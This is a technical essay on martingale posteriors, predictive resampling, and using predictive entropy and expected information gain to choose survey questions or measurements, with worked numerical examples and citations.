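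$$\Pi_\infty(A\mid x_{1:n})=P\bigl(\theta(F_\infty)\in A\mid x_{1:n}\bigr).$$

Fong and colleagues define many such quantities as the value that minimises an average loss over $F_\infty$. Squared error gives the mean and absolute error gives the median. A model's negative log-likelihood gives its best-fitting parameter value, even if no value fits perfectly. If the predictive rule comes from a prior and likelihood, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the same model, the martingale posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

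A Bayesian could also obtain a distribution for the median by placing a prior on all possible distributions. Predictive resampling needs only a rule for the next observation. Fong and colleagues used it to estimate the number of peaks in the distribution of the 82 galaxy speeds. Their copula rule favoured four peaks, while the conventional mixture model favoured five. (Counting peaks requires a smooth curve, so they computed this quantity from the final forecast instead of the simulated values themselves.)

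Since forecasts can converge without the martingale condition, Ng and colleagues call the name "martingale posterior" a misnomer.

When the population is finite, the simulation should stop at its actual size. Suppose ten of a firm's 20 employees have answered a yes-or-no question and seven said yes. Under the uniform prior, the share of yes answers among all 20 has a standard deviation of 0.097, compared with 0.131 for an infinite population. It is smaller because half the firm has already answered.

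### The cost of stopping early

If the population is infinite, stopping the simulation at N leaves out some uncertainty. Fong and colleagues illustrate predictive resampling with the earlier normal model, in which the noise and the prior both have variance 1. They generated ten observations with a true mean of 2, which gave a posterior mean of 1.84 and a posterior variance of 1/11.

The forecast for the eleventh observation is normal with mean 1.84 and variance 12/11. If the simulated value is 3, the posterior mean moves a twelfth of the way towards it, to 1.94. The posterior mean then moves a thirteenth of the way towards the next simulated value, and so on. Fong and colleagues simulated 1,000 further observations per run. The posterior mean settled at a different value in each run, and the distribution of these means was very close to the exact posterior.

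We can calculate the remaining discrepancy. After i observations, the forecast has variance (i+2)/(i+1), and the next observation moves the posterior mean by 1/(i+2) of the distance between them. The variance of this move is

$$\frac{1}{(i+2)^2}\cdot\frac{i+2}{i+1}=\frac{1}{(i+1)(i+2)}=\frac{1}{i+1}-\frac{1}{i+2}.$$

The moves are uncorrelated because the posterior mean is a martingale, so their variances add up. In the sum from i = n to i = N−1, all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

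$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\theta_N\mid y_{1:n})=\frac{1}{n+1}-\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $\bar\theta_N$ is the posterior mean after N observations. With n = 10 and N = 1,010, the simulated variance is 0.0899, compared with the exact 0.0909. The missing 1/(N+1) is the posterior variance that would remain after N real observations.

In this example the simulation loses only 1.1% of the variance, and the first 11 simulated observations account for half of the total variance. But the share lost is about n/N, so larger real data sets need more simulated observations. With 1,000 real observations and 1,000 simulated ones, half the variance is missing and the intervals are 29% too narrow. Fong and colleagues simulate 5,000 observations by default, which is ample for 50 real observations but not for 5,000.

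*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (Xu, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies this problem for directions, such as those of winds and ocean currents. By its formula, simulating 1,000 steps after 500 real observations leaves out a third of the variance. In large samples, an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would then do so only about 89% of the time.

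Xu and colleagues correct for stopping a simulation early by adding a random normal draw with the variance of the omitted steps. They use a normal draw because the remaining movement late in a simulation is the sum of many small steps, which is approximately normal. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, 2026) does the same for regression, using a method that also gives the omitted variance. It stops at N = 10n, which without the added draw would omit about 10% of the variance and make intervals about 5% too narrow. Under the paper's default rule, the draw makes the variance exactly right for any N.

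The real observations stay in the completed data set with weight n/N, so they shift the result if they differ systematically from what the rule generates. This shift has to be small compared with the statistical error, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026) conclude in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* that it is enough for N to be much larger than $n^{3/2}$, which means well over 1,000 for a hundred real observations and well over a million for ten thousand.

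### Past updates and the width of the interval

For large samples, Fortini and Petrone offer an approximation that needs no simulation. Let $P_m(t)$ be the forecast probability, after m observations, that the next one will be at most t. The update caused by observation m is $\Delta_m=P_m(t)-P_{m-1}(t)$. Define

$$V_n=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}m^2\Delta_m^2.$$

If the rule meets the martingale condition and its updates shrink suitably, the limit of the forecasts is approximately normal, with mean $P_n(t)$ and variance $V_n/n$. A 95% interval is therefore

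$$P_n(t)\pm1.96\sqrt{V_n/n}.$$

The formula works because the forecaster's uncertainty about the limit is uncertainty about the sum of all future updates. The updates are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Updates usually shrink in proportion to $1/m$, so $m\Delta_m$ stays at roughly the same typical size $c$. The variance of the sum is then about $c^2/(n+1)^2+c^2/(n+2)^2+\ldots$, or roughly $c^2/n$. The quantity $V_n$ estimates $c^2$ from the updates so far.

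For a coin, the same calculation can use the forecasts for heads. Under the uniform prior, seven heads followed by three tails give a standard deviation of 0.120, compared with 0.131 for the exact posterior. If the three tails come third, sixth and ninth, the formula gives 0.112, because it depends on the earlier forecasts as well as the final one. Ten tosses are too few for a large-sample formula to be accurate, but both answers are close enough to be useful.

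Fortini and Petrone warn that small updates may also mean that a rule is learning poorly. In the extreme case, the forecast never changes, so $V_n=0$ and the interval has zero width whatever the data. Predictive resampling would not reveal the problem, since the simulated forecasts would never change either.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. A rule that moves half as far after each observation gives about half the uncertainty, even though it has used the data less. For the same reason, Fong and colleagues had to enlarge the later updates in their copula rule. Fortini and Petrone consider it an open problem how to choose updates that both converge and learn efficiently.

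Updates can also meet the martingale condition but have the wrong scale. Some fast methods adjust an estimate by the score, which is the slope of the log-probability of the new observation with respect to the parameter. For normal observations with variance 4, the score is a quarter of the distance between the observation and the estimated mean. If each step is the score divided by the number of observations, the simulated variance is 1/(4n), when it should be 4/n. Xu and colleagues correct this once, at the end of each run, by dividing the total movement by the Fisher information, which measures the information an observation carries about the parameter. The Fisher information here is 1/4, so dividing by it multiplies the movement by four and the variance by 16.

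### Drawing future inputs in a regression

A regression predicts an outcome from inputs, such as blood pressure from age and weight. To simulate a future patient, the forecaster must draw the inputs as well as forecast the outcome. Forecasters usually draw the inputs from the records already observed. Sun and Fong (2026), in *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression*, show that this can give the wrong posterior even when the outcome forecasts are exactly Bayesian.

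One experiment used 100 simulated records with 400 inputs each and a linear model whose exact posterior is available. The result of predictive resampling differed from this posterior when future inputs were drawn from the observed records, but agreed with it when they were drawn from the true distribution of inputs or simply from independent standard normal distributions.

Suppose two inputs have the same value in every record. Coefficients of 1 and 3 then predict the same outcomes as coefficients of 2 and 2, so the data determine only their sum. Reusing the observed inputs preserves this ambiguity however long the simulation runs. With 400 inputs and 100 records, at least 300 independent combinations of coefficients have no effect on any prediction. In Sun and Fong's example, the estimates of these combinations never change during the simulation, so predictive resampling gives them no uncertainty,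 although the data contain no information about them. The simulation can still converge, so a convergence check would not detect the error.

Under exact Bayesian forecasts, any distribution of inputs that identifies the coefficients leads to the same posterior. Faster approximate rules may lack this property. For example, one rule for a single coefficient multiplies each forecast error by the input and divides by the number of observations. If the simulated inputs have variance κ², the simulated posterior variance is about κ²/n, so doubling the variance of the simulated inputs would double the posterior variance even though the real data hadn't changed.

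Sun and Fong propose rescaling each update so that the mean and covariance of the simulated posterior no longer depend on the inputs, which lets the forecaster choose inputs for convenience. More widely spread inputs make each simulated record more informative, so fewer records are needed. Agnoletto and colleagues obtain the same invariance with their default rule, and save time by using one sequence of future inputs for every run. In tests with 50 inputs, reusing the sequence gave nearly the same intervals as drawing new inputs for each run and was about 80 times faster.

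### Coverage and the bagged correction

Even with a long enough simulation and suitable inputs, the resulting intervals may be too narrow. The coverage of a 95% interval is the share of repeated data sets for which it contains the true value. For good coverage, the spread of the simulated results must match how much their centre would vary from one real data set to another. Wang and colleagues show that a wrong predictive rule can produce the wrong spread even if it centres the results correctly.

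The simplest example concerns a population mean. The rule updates the mean correctly, but simulates observations with only half the variance of the real data. The simulated posterior therefore has half the variance it should, and in theory its 95% intervals contain the true mean only 83% of the time. Measured coverage ranged from 77% to 86% across several sample sizes and distributions, with 200 data sets for each.

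They correct this by starting the runs from bootstrap samples of the real data. They draw 50 samples, run 20 simulations from each, and pool the 1,000 results. Averaging over bootstrap samples like this is known as bagging. The spread between the samples shows how much the centre varies with the data, and the runs within each sample add the variance from the rule. In the example, the total variance is 1.5 times the correct value, so the intervals are somewhat too wide. Coverage rose to between 97% and 99.5%.

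If the rule is correct, bagging doubles a variance that was already right and makes intervals about 41% wider in large samples. The number of simulated observations stays the same, but bagging requires fitting the rule once for each bootstrap sample.

A harder test used 250 records and 200 coefficients, of which 50 were nonzero. The rule assumed constant noise, but the noise in the simulated data was larger for some inputs. The table shows coverage and average interval length for the nonzero coefficients. Ridge regression shrinks all coefficients towards zero, while the spike-and-slab method shrinks the small ones much more strongly than the large ones.

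| Noise in the data | Starting estimate | Ordinary coverage | Bagged coverage | Ordinary length | Bagged length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, as assumed | Ridge | 90.5% | 91.4% | 0.72 | 2.77 |
| Constant, as assumed | Spike-and-slab | 83.5% | 92.7% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Varying | Ridge | 78.5% | 92.4% | 0.72 | 2.84 |
| Varying | Spike-and-slab | 70.2% | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Bagging helped greatly when the noise assumption was wrong, but it made the ridge intervals almost four times as long. When the assumption was right, the longer intervals raised coverage by less than one percentage point. One likely reason for the length is that a bootstrap sample of 250 records contains only about 158 distinct records, too few to determine 200 coefficients without heavy shrinkage. The spike-and-slab results support the method much more strongly.

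Conventional Bayesian inference did no better than ordinary predictive resampling here. With the same ridge prior and varying noise, its coverage was 78.7%, so the problem came from the assumed noise, not the simulation. Bagging the conventional posterior worked about as well as bagging the simulated one, but it can be slow when the posterior has no formula. With the spike-and-slab prior, bagging the conventional posterior took about 23 minutes for one data set, while bagged predictive resampling took 28 seconds.

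Bagging widens intervals but does not ensure that they are centred correctly. In theory, the intervals have adequate coverage for the value to which the rule converges as real data accumulate, which may not be the true value. Bias in a finite sample can also make coverage inadequate. Wang and colleagues tested a rule for estimating quantiles on skewed data, measuring coverage of the rule's own long-run value. For the 75th percentile, ordinary intervals had coverage of only 33% to 45%, and bagging raised this to between 81% and 93%. With 100 observations, the centre of the bagged results was still too high by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.24 without bagging.

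## Estimating predictive entropy for a chosen set of observations

A forecaster often only wants to know how uncertain she is and how much one more question would help. She can estimate both from the entropy of future observations, once she has decided which observations to include, so she may not need a full distribution for the parameter.

### Choosing the target set

The smallest target set is the next observation. Estimating its entropy takes one forecast and no simulation, and it is the right choice if she has nothing else to predict. But, as the three coins with the same forecast showed, this entropy can't separate noise from ignorance.

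Trained models can also be about equally good at predicting single outcomes but differ in how well they predict several jointly. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared neural networks designed to represent their own uncertainty with a single ordinary network. After tuning, most were not significantly better than the ordinary network at predicting one outcome, but clear differences appeared in their joint predictions of ten outcomes.

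A second option is to use a fixed list of held-out questions. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the elicitation method of Wang and colleagues from individuals to groups of survey respondents. The system chooses from 20 candidate questions and tries to predict the answers to five others. Those five answers represent only the aspects of a person that affect them. If all five are about taxes, the target set leaves out the person's views on religion, however uncertain these are. Accuracy stayed roughly the same when Wang and colleagues varied the number of target questions, so a short list may be enough if it covers the right subjects.

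As a block of future observations gets longer, the expected fall in its entropy approaches the information a question carries about the parameter, but noise makes up more of the total entropy and the simulation has more chances to go wrong. A longer block also doesn't guarantee that the observations are related. If each observation has an input with hundreds of dimensions, ten random inputs may be nearly unrelated. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore builds its targets around random pairs of inputs.

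### Two estimators

Let the targets be $Y_1,\ldots,Y_K$ and the history h. To estimate their joint entropy, the forecaster draws an answer to the first target, adds it to the history, draws an answer to the second, and continues to the end of the list. She repeats this M times and averages the surprise of the simulated blocks:

$$\hat H_{\text{joint}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{1}{p\bigl(y_k^{(m)}\mid h,\,y_{1:k-1}^{(m)}\bigr)}.$$

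The inner sum is the negative logarithm of the whole block's probability, because that probability is the product of the one-step forecasts.

The summed marginal entropy needs only one forecast per target, always from the real history:

$$\hat H_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(Y_k\mid h).$$

If each question has a short list of possible answers, she can calculate every term exactly from the forecast, without simulating anything.

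The two quantities differ by the information that the targets share. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, call this difference the total correlation. By the chain rule, the joint entropy is the sum of each target's entropy given the targets before it. Subtracting term by term gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(Y_k\mid h)-H(Y_{1:K}\mid h)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}I(Y_k;Y_{1:k-1}\mid h).$$

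Mittal and colleagues prove that the right-hand side also equals the expected extra log loss from forecasting every target from the current history alone, instead of adding each outcome to the history before forecasting the next. The proof assumes that the model matches the true process. In their experiment with noisy observations of random curves, a trained transformer also had a higher loss when it forecast each target without using the earlier ones.

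For exchangeable observations, the difference arises because the sum includes the same uncertainty about the parameter several times. If a coin's bias has a uniform prior, 0.279 bits of each toss's entropy come from not knowing the bias. Over ten tosses, these contributions add up to 2.79 bits, but the tosses together provide only 1.23 bits of information about the bias. The remaining 1.55 bits are the total correlation.

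Mittal and colleagues also give a formula for their earlier normal example, in which the noise has variance τ² and the forecaster's current distribution for θ has variance σ². The information that m future observations share is

$$\frac m2\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\Bigr)-\frac12\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{m\,\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\Bigr).$$

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The first term is m times the information that one observation carries about θ, and the second is the information that all m carry together. If the two variances are equal and m is 10, the terms are 3.47 and 1.20, so the difference is 2.27 nats. After ten real observations, σ² has fallen to τ²/11 and the difference for the next ten is only 0.11 nats, so the choice of estimator matters most at the start.

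### A definition of uncertainty about a respondent

Wang and colleagues define uncertainty about a person as the joint entropy of her future answers. Ding and colleagues use the sum instead:

$$H(U_v\mid\mathcal H^v_{t-1}):=\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_h}H(Y^v_x\mid X=x,\mathcal H^v_{t-1}).$$

Here $U_v$ is the latent parameter of respondent v, $\mathcal H^v_{t-1}$ is her history before round t, $\mathcal X_h$ is the list of held-out questions, and $Y^v_x$ is her answer to question x. The symbol := marks the equation as a definition, not a theorem, even though the left-hand side looks like the entropy of the parameter given the history. Ding and colleagues describe the right-hand side as a proxy.

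The two sides can differ greatly if the left-hand side has its usual meaning. Suppose we know everything about a respondent's outlook, but she answers five yes-or-no questions as if tossing a fair coin for each. The sum is 5 bits, although we have nothing left to learn about her outlook. If instead her five answers are certain but we know nothing about her other views, the sum is zero.

The paper's theory relies on forecasts converging under the martingale condition. This convergence justifies predicting answers instead of modelling U directly, but it doesn't make the entropy of five answers equal to the entropy of U. The paper's consistency theorem also concerns a copula rule for continuous data, while its experiments use a fine-tuned Llama model on multiple-choice answers.

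The expected fall in the sum of the targets' separate entropies excludes the noise, as the expected fall in joint entropy does, but the two measures can still rank questions differently. Suppose the five targets are rewordings of one question that a respondent always answers consistently, and a candidate question gives 0.3 bits of information about the answer. The joint entropy falls by 0.3 bits, while the sum falls by 1.5 bits because it counts the same information five times.

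The sum can also miss information. Suppose one target is whether a respondent supports a tax cut and another is whether she supports gun control. The forecaster gives all four combinations a probability of 1/4. A candidate question asks whether her views on the two issues match the same party's platform. The answer leaves each forecast at 1/2, so the sum does not fall. But it rules out two of the four combinations, so the joint entropy falls by 1 bit. Koenen and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, component-by-component measures miss the effect of an input that changes only the dependence between outcomes.

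The sum is still the right measure for some purposes. If a forecaster must predict each target separately from the same history and is scored by log loss, the sum equals her expected total loss. Ding and colleagues judge their system by its accuracy on individual target questions, so the sum is better suited to their evaluation than to measuring "uncertainty about U". They also add up the sums of all respondents in a group. If everyone's answers depend on the same unknown event, such as a recent scandal, this total counts the uncertainty about that event once for each person.

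### Counting the forecasts

To find the expected gain from a candidate question, the forecaster considers each possible answer, adds it to the history and forecasts every target again. With 20 candidates, four possible answers to each and five targets, this takes 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 forecasts. The forecaster also needs five forecasts for the starting entropies and 20 for the probabilities of the candidates' answers. For 1,000 respondents, the 400 forecasts become 400,000 in every round.

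Joint entropy takes more forecasts to estimate, because each target's forecast depends on the answers to the targets before it. Enumerating every combination of answers to five targets takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 forecasts per history, or 27,280 for the 80 histories that the candidates produce. Simulating 100 blocks would take about 500 forecasts per history, so enumeration takes less computation here. With ten targets, enumeration would take 349,525 forecasts per history and simulation only about 1,000.

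### Simulation noise and units

Entropy estimates from simulation can be too noisy to measure the small differences that matter. For example, if the target set is ten tosses of a coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads, observing one earlier toss lowers their joint entropy by 0.223 bits on average. If the forecaster estimates the entropy before and after that toss from separate sets of 100 simulated ten-toss blocks, the difference has a standard error of 0.42 bits, almost twice the reduction she wants to measure.

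She can estimate the gain much more precisely by using the same simulations for both entropies. In each run she simulates the earlier toss and then the ten targets, and computes the probability of those ten results with and without the earlier toss in the history. The average logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities estimates the gain directly. With 100 runs, the standard error of this estimate is 0.07 bits.

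Changing the unit of measurement for a continuous target doesn't affect the expected gain, but it does affect the percentage reduction in entropy. The entropy can even be negative, as it is for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, where it equals −1.27 bits. A similar problem arises when a language model writes numbers as digits, because each extra decimal place adds about 3.3 bits once the digits are finer than the model can predict. The forecaster should fix the units and the rounding before comparing levels of entropy.

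### A wrong model

A larger simulation can't correct a wrong predictive rule, because the rule both generates and scores the outcomes. Suppose a rule gives heads a probability of 0.9 for a coin that is actually fair. The average surprise is 0.47 bits in the rule's own simulations but 1.74 bits on real tosses.

Wang and colleagues bound the damage. If q is the true distribution of the target Z, and p is the model's distribution after the questions that look best in simulation, then

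$$E_q[\log p(Z)]\;\ge\;E_p[\log p(Z)]-\sqrt{E_p[\log^2p(Z)]\;\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The left-hand side is the model's average log-probability on real outcomes, and the first term on the right is its average on simulated ones. χ² measures how far the two distributions differ, with most weight on outcomes to which the model assigns low probability. In the coin example, χ² is 1.78 and the bound on the average loss is 1.88 bits, close to the actual 1.74. χ² is unknown in practice because it depends on the true distribution, so the bound is mainly useful for explaining why a model can do very well in simulation and still do badly with people.

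### Negative gains

The forecasts used to calculate an expected gain can also show that a rule breaks the martingale condition. Suppose the rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a target question, but would lower this to 0.5 after every answer to a candidate question. The entropy would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the estimated gain is −0.53 bits.

Coherent forecasts can't produce a negative expected gain, because today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, and a mixture has at least as much entropy as its components have on average. A single surprising answer can still raise the entropy. If the forecaster estimated the gain by simulating answers, she should check that a negative estimate is larger in size than its standard error before concluding that her forecasts are incoherent.

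An incoherent rule can also produce a positive gain. If the forecast were 0.5 now and 0.9 after every answer, the estimated gain would be +0.53 bits. This case is more harmful, because a system that looks for the largest gain would choose that question. The test described earlier, which compares the current forecast with the weighted average of the later ones, detects both cases using numbers the forecaster has already computed.

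She can also replace the starting entropy with the entropy of that average forecast. Both false gains then become zero, since every answer leads to the same forecast. The rule is still incoherent, but a shift that doesn't depend on the answer no longer counts as a gain or loss.

Two recent tests look for the same fault across many forecasts. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses each change in a language model's belief on the belief before it. The slope should be zero, because the current forecast should not predict the direction of the next update. A positive slope means the model becomes more entrenched in its existing belief, and a negative slope means it overreacts.

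*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) adds a test that compares how far a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. For a coherent forecaster with a single probability p, the expected squared change in p equals the expected fall in p(1−p). With a uniform prior, the first toss moves p from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, and both quantities are 1/36. In the first faulty example, p moves from 0.9 to 0.5, so the squared change is 0.16, but p(1−p) rises by 0.16 instead of falling. The test does not detect the fault in the second example because the two quantities are always equal when p starts at 0.5.

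Both tests can mislead when the measured beliefs are noisy. If one reading is too high by chance, the next change will tend to be downward, which looks like overreaction. The biochemical study corrects its regression for this by using an earlier belief that does not share that noise.

### Estimated and actual reductions

Even a coherent rule gives only an estimate of the uncertainty that real data will remove, and the estimate can be poor when data are few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows why with tests on two problems that have exact formulas. In one, the data were tosses of a fair coin, and the model had a Beta prior for the bias. In the other, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, both of which the model had to infer. The results were averaged over 50 random seeds. The updating was exact and the forecasts were sure to converge to the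 truth, so the errors could only come from simulating future data with a model that had not yet learned enough.

The estimated reduction in entropy can have the wrong sign. After one head from a fair coin, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. She estimates that 0.197 bits of this are reducible. But her forecast will eventually settle at 1/2, where the entropy is 1 bit, so her uncertainty about a toss will rise by 0.082 bits. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she estimates a reduction of 0.0007 bits, and the actual change is zero.

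The actual reduction also depends on how the data are gathered, since different questions yield different information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* cites earlier experiments with little data in which treating all the entropy as reducible would have been more accurate than using the model's estimate.

### Total entropy in tabular models

Sometimes the forecaster wants to estimate the noise term itself. A doctor deciding which test to order wants to know how uncertain the diagnosis would remain once the result is known. This remaining uncertainty comes from chance and from features that nobody has measured. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, study how to estimate it from old records with models such as TabPFN. They show that, in expectation under the posterior, the total entropy of the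 model's forecast exceeds this remaining uncertainty by exactly the reducible part.

Judging tests by total entropy makes rarely used ones look less informative than they are. Suppose only two past patients had a certain result on a rarely used test, and both were ill. With a uniform prior, the forecast of illness is 3/4 and the total entropy is 0.811 bits. Expected noise accounts for 0.661 bits, and the other 0.150 are reducible because they come from having seen so few patients. If 224 of 298 patients with some result on a common test were ill, the forecast is again 3/4, but the reducible part is only about 0.002 bits. The two results look equally informative by total entropy, although the expected noise is lower for the rarely used test.

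Kobayashi and colleagues correct this by drawing possible long-run distributions, computing the entropy of each and averaging the results. In simulations with known answers, the correction reduced the bias and improved the ranking of tests, especially when many values were missing. It also reduced the bias on intensive-care records used to predict sepsis, but did not improve the ranking. They suggest the corrections were too imprecise to change the order.

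The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is harder to verify. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes that no ground truth exists for reducible uncertainty, so it checks whether its estimates behave sensibly, for example by falling as data accumulate and being largest far from the observed inputs. The second check failed on two standard artificial data sets. Far from the data, TabPFN gave both classes equal probability, yet the method reported little reducible uncertainty. A forecaster who relied on this estimate would conclude that she had little to learn from collecting data there.

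### Checking against real answers

Held-out answers from real people provide an independent check. Wang and colleagues sorted their forecasts into ten bins by the probability of the favoured answer, then compared the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. After one, four and eight questions, the two were close on opinion surveys, mathematics questions and a Twenty Questions game. (A language model wrote the answers for the game, so only the first two data sets involve people.)

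Ding and colleagues used two scores that also reward informative forecasts. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits, so a forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over four options scores 4. They trained on respondents from the American South and tested on respondents from the West, which is a harder test than a random split. Their full system scored best on both measures after the first round.

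One of the comparison methods had a language model guess the answers of people it had not asked, then treated the guesses as real answers. Its calibration often got worse over the rounds, mainly as measured by perplexity. This is a sign of overconfidence, because perplexity penalises a very low probability for the true answer much more heavily than the Brier score does. The entropy of such a system falls from round to round even when the system has learned little.

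Good calibration on single answers does not show that the joint forecasts are right. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two agents forecasting coin tosses. The first is certain that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. The second assigns probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. In a large collection of coins, two thirds of them two-headed and the rest two-tailed, both agents would be perfectly calibrated on one toss per coin. Two tosses per coin would distinguish them, because the first agent expects two tails from 1/9 of the coins and the second from 1/3. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) builds on this idea by training models to predict pairs of answers, then testing the calibration of the resulting uncertainty estimates.

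The forecaster can test entropy estimates more directly. The surprise of the real target answers, averaged over many respondents, should equal the entropy that the rule predicted. To test predicted gains, the forecaster records how much this surprise falls after asking a question, averages the drop over respondents, and compares it with the gain that the rule predicted.

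## Choosing the next question or measurement

A forecaster who can estimate the entropy of future observations can use it to choose her next question. For each candidate question, she estimates how much the answer would lower that entropy on average, and she asks the one with the largest expected reduction. The idea dates from the 1950s, when statisticians applied it to the entropy of the parameter.

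### Information about the parameter

The British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) that an experiment is worth the Shannon information it should provide about the parameter. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". If $Y_x$ is the answer to question x and h is the history so far, the expected information gain is

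$$\mathrm{EIG}(\theta;x)=H(\theta\mid h)-H(\theta\mid Y_x,h).$$

This is the mutual information between the parameter and the answer. Because mutual information is symmetric, the forecaster can also compute it from the answer's side:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\theta;x)=H(Y_x\mid h)-H(Y_x\mid\theta,h).$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer, and the second is the noise that would remain if she knew θ.

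According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), José Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification in 1979 for Lindley's measure, which Lindley had not derived from decision theory. Suppose the forecaster must report a probability distribution for θ, and her penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the true value. Lindley's measure is then the expected fall in her penalty.

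The second formula shows when a popular shortcut, "maximum entropy sampling", works. The forecaster asks the question whose answer is most uncertain. If every answer is equally noisy, as when she measures the temperature in different places with the same thermometer, this also maximises the information about θ. Survey questions differ in how noisy their answers are, so the shortcut can favour a question that people answer almost at random.

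In machine learning, choosing which data to label is called active learning. David MacKay proposed Lindley's measure for it in 1992, and Neil Houlsby and colleagues popularised the measure in 2011 as Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. The name fits the second formula, which is large when each plausible value of θ gives a confident prediction of the answer but the predictions differ.

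### The selection loop

In the predictive version, a target set Z of future observations takes the place of θ:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(Z;x)=H(Z\mid h)-\sum_y p(y\mid x,h)\,H(Z\mid h,(x,y)).$$

A forecaster needs only a predictive rule to calculate this. She proceeds as follows:

1. For a candidate question, forecast the probability of each possible answer.
2. Add one of these answers to the history as if the person had given it, update the forecasts for the targets, and compute their entropy.
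3. Repeat step 2 for the other answers, and average the entropies using the probabilities from step 1.
4. Subtract this average from the current entropy of the targets.
5. Do the same for every other candidate, and ask the question with the largest result.
6. Add the real answer to the history and start again.

The current entropy is the same for every candidate question, so the best question is also the one that leaves the least entropy on average. If the forecaster's penalty on the targets is logarithmic, this question minimises the penalty she expects to incur once she has heard the answer.

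For example, suppose respondents belong to two equally common types, A and B. People of type A answer yes to question 1 with probability 0.9, and people of type B with probability 0.1. Both types answer yes to question 2 with probability 0.5. The target is the answer to a third question, to which people of type A say yes with probability 0.8 and people of type B with probability 0.2.

Before asking anything, the forecaster gives yes a probability of 1/2 on all three questions, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. If the respondent says yes to question 1, the probability of type A is 0.9, and the forecast for the target rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the respondent says no, it falls to 0.26. Either way, the target's entropy becomes 0.827 bits, so question 1 has an expected gain of 0.173 bits. Either answer to question 2 leaves the forecast for the target at 1/2, so its gain is zero.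 A forecaster who looked only at the entropy of the answers would have no reason to prefer question 1 to question 2.

The types help explain the arithmetic, but the loop doesn't use them. A sequence model trained on past respondents could learn to forecast 0.74 after a yes without representing any types.

### Information about the target

An answer to Question 1 moves the probability of type A from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, which lowers the entropy of the type from 1 bit to 0.469. The answer provides 0.531 bits of information about the type, roughly three times as much as it provides about the target.

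As with the coin tosses, the gain about a future observation cannot exceed the gain about the parameter. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2011), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, prove this for all observations that are independent given the parameter. In that case, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(\theta;Y_x\mid h)=I(Z;Y_x\mid h)+I(\theta;Y_x\mid Z,h).$$

In the example, 0.531 = 0.173 + 0.358. The last term is the information about the type that someone would still gain from the answer to question 1 after seeing the answer to the target question. The inequality can fail if answers influence each other directly, for instance because people try to be consistent with their previous answers.

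The gap widens with more data. A hundred tosses of coin C, whose bias has a uniform prior, give about ten times as much information about the bias as about the next toss.

The difference in size between the two gains matters because they can rank questions in different orders. For example, a third candidate question might ask about a trait that half the population has, that everyone reports truthfully, and that is unrelated to the other questions. Its answer gives one bit of information about the person and none about the target. A forecaster who maximises information about the parameter would ask it before question 1.

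Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) show in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that measurements can give a forecaster a lot of information about a latent parameter and almost none about what she wants to predict. In their example, she learns an unknown curve from noisy measurements of its height, and the correlation between the heights at two points a distance d apart is $e^{-d^2}$. She wants to predict the curve between 0 and 1 but measures it at 4, 8, 12 and 16. Each measurement gives her about half a bit of information about the curve, or about 2 bits in total. But even the nearest measurement, at 4, has a correlation of only about 0.0001 with the height at 1. If she takes M measurements, at M, 2M and so on up to M², the information about the curve grows without limit as M increases, while the information about the heights between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

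They therefore recommend the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which is the expected gain in information about the label of a single input drawn at random from those the forecaster expects to face. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to MacKay, who in 1992 also proposed averaging the gain over a fixed set of predictions. The same paper examines a joint version for a whole set of targets. For a fixed list of targets, EPIG is the expected fall in the sum of their marginal entropies, divided by the number of targets, while the joint version corresponds to their joint predictive entropy.

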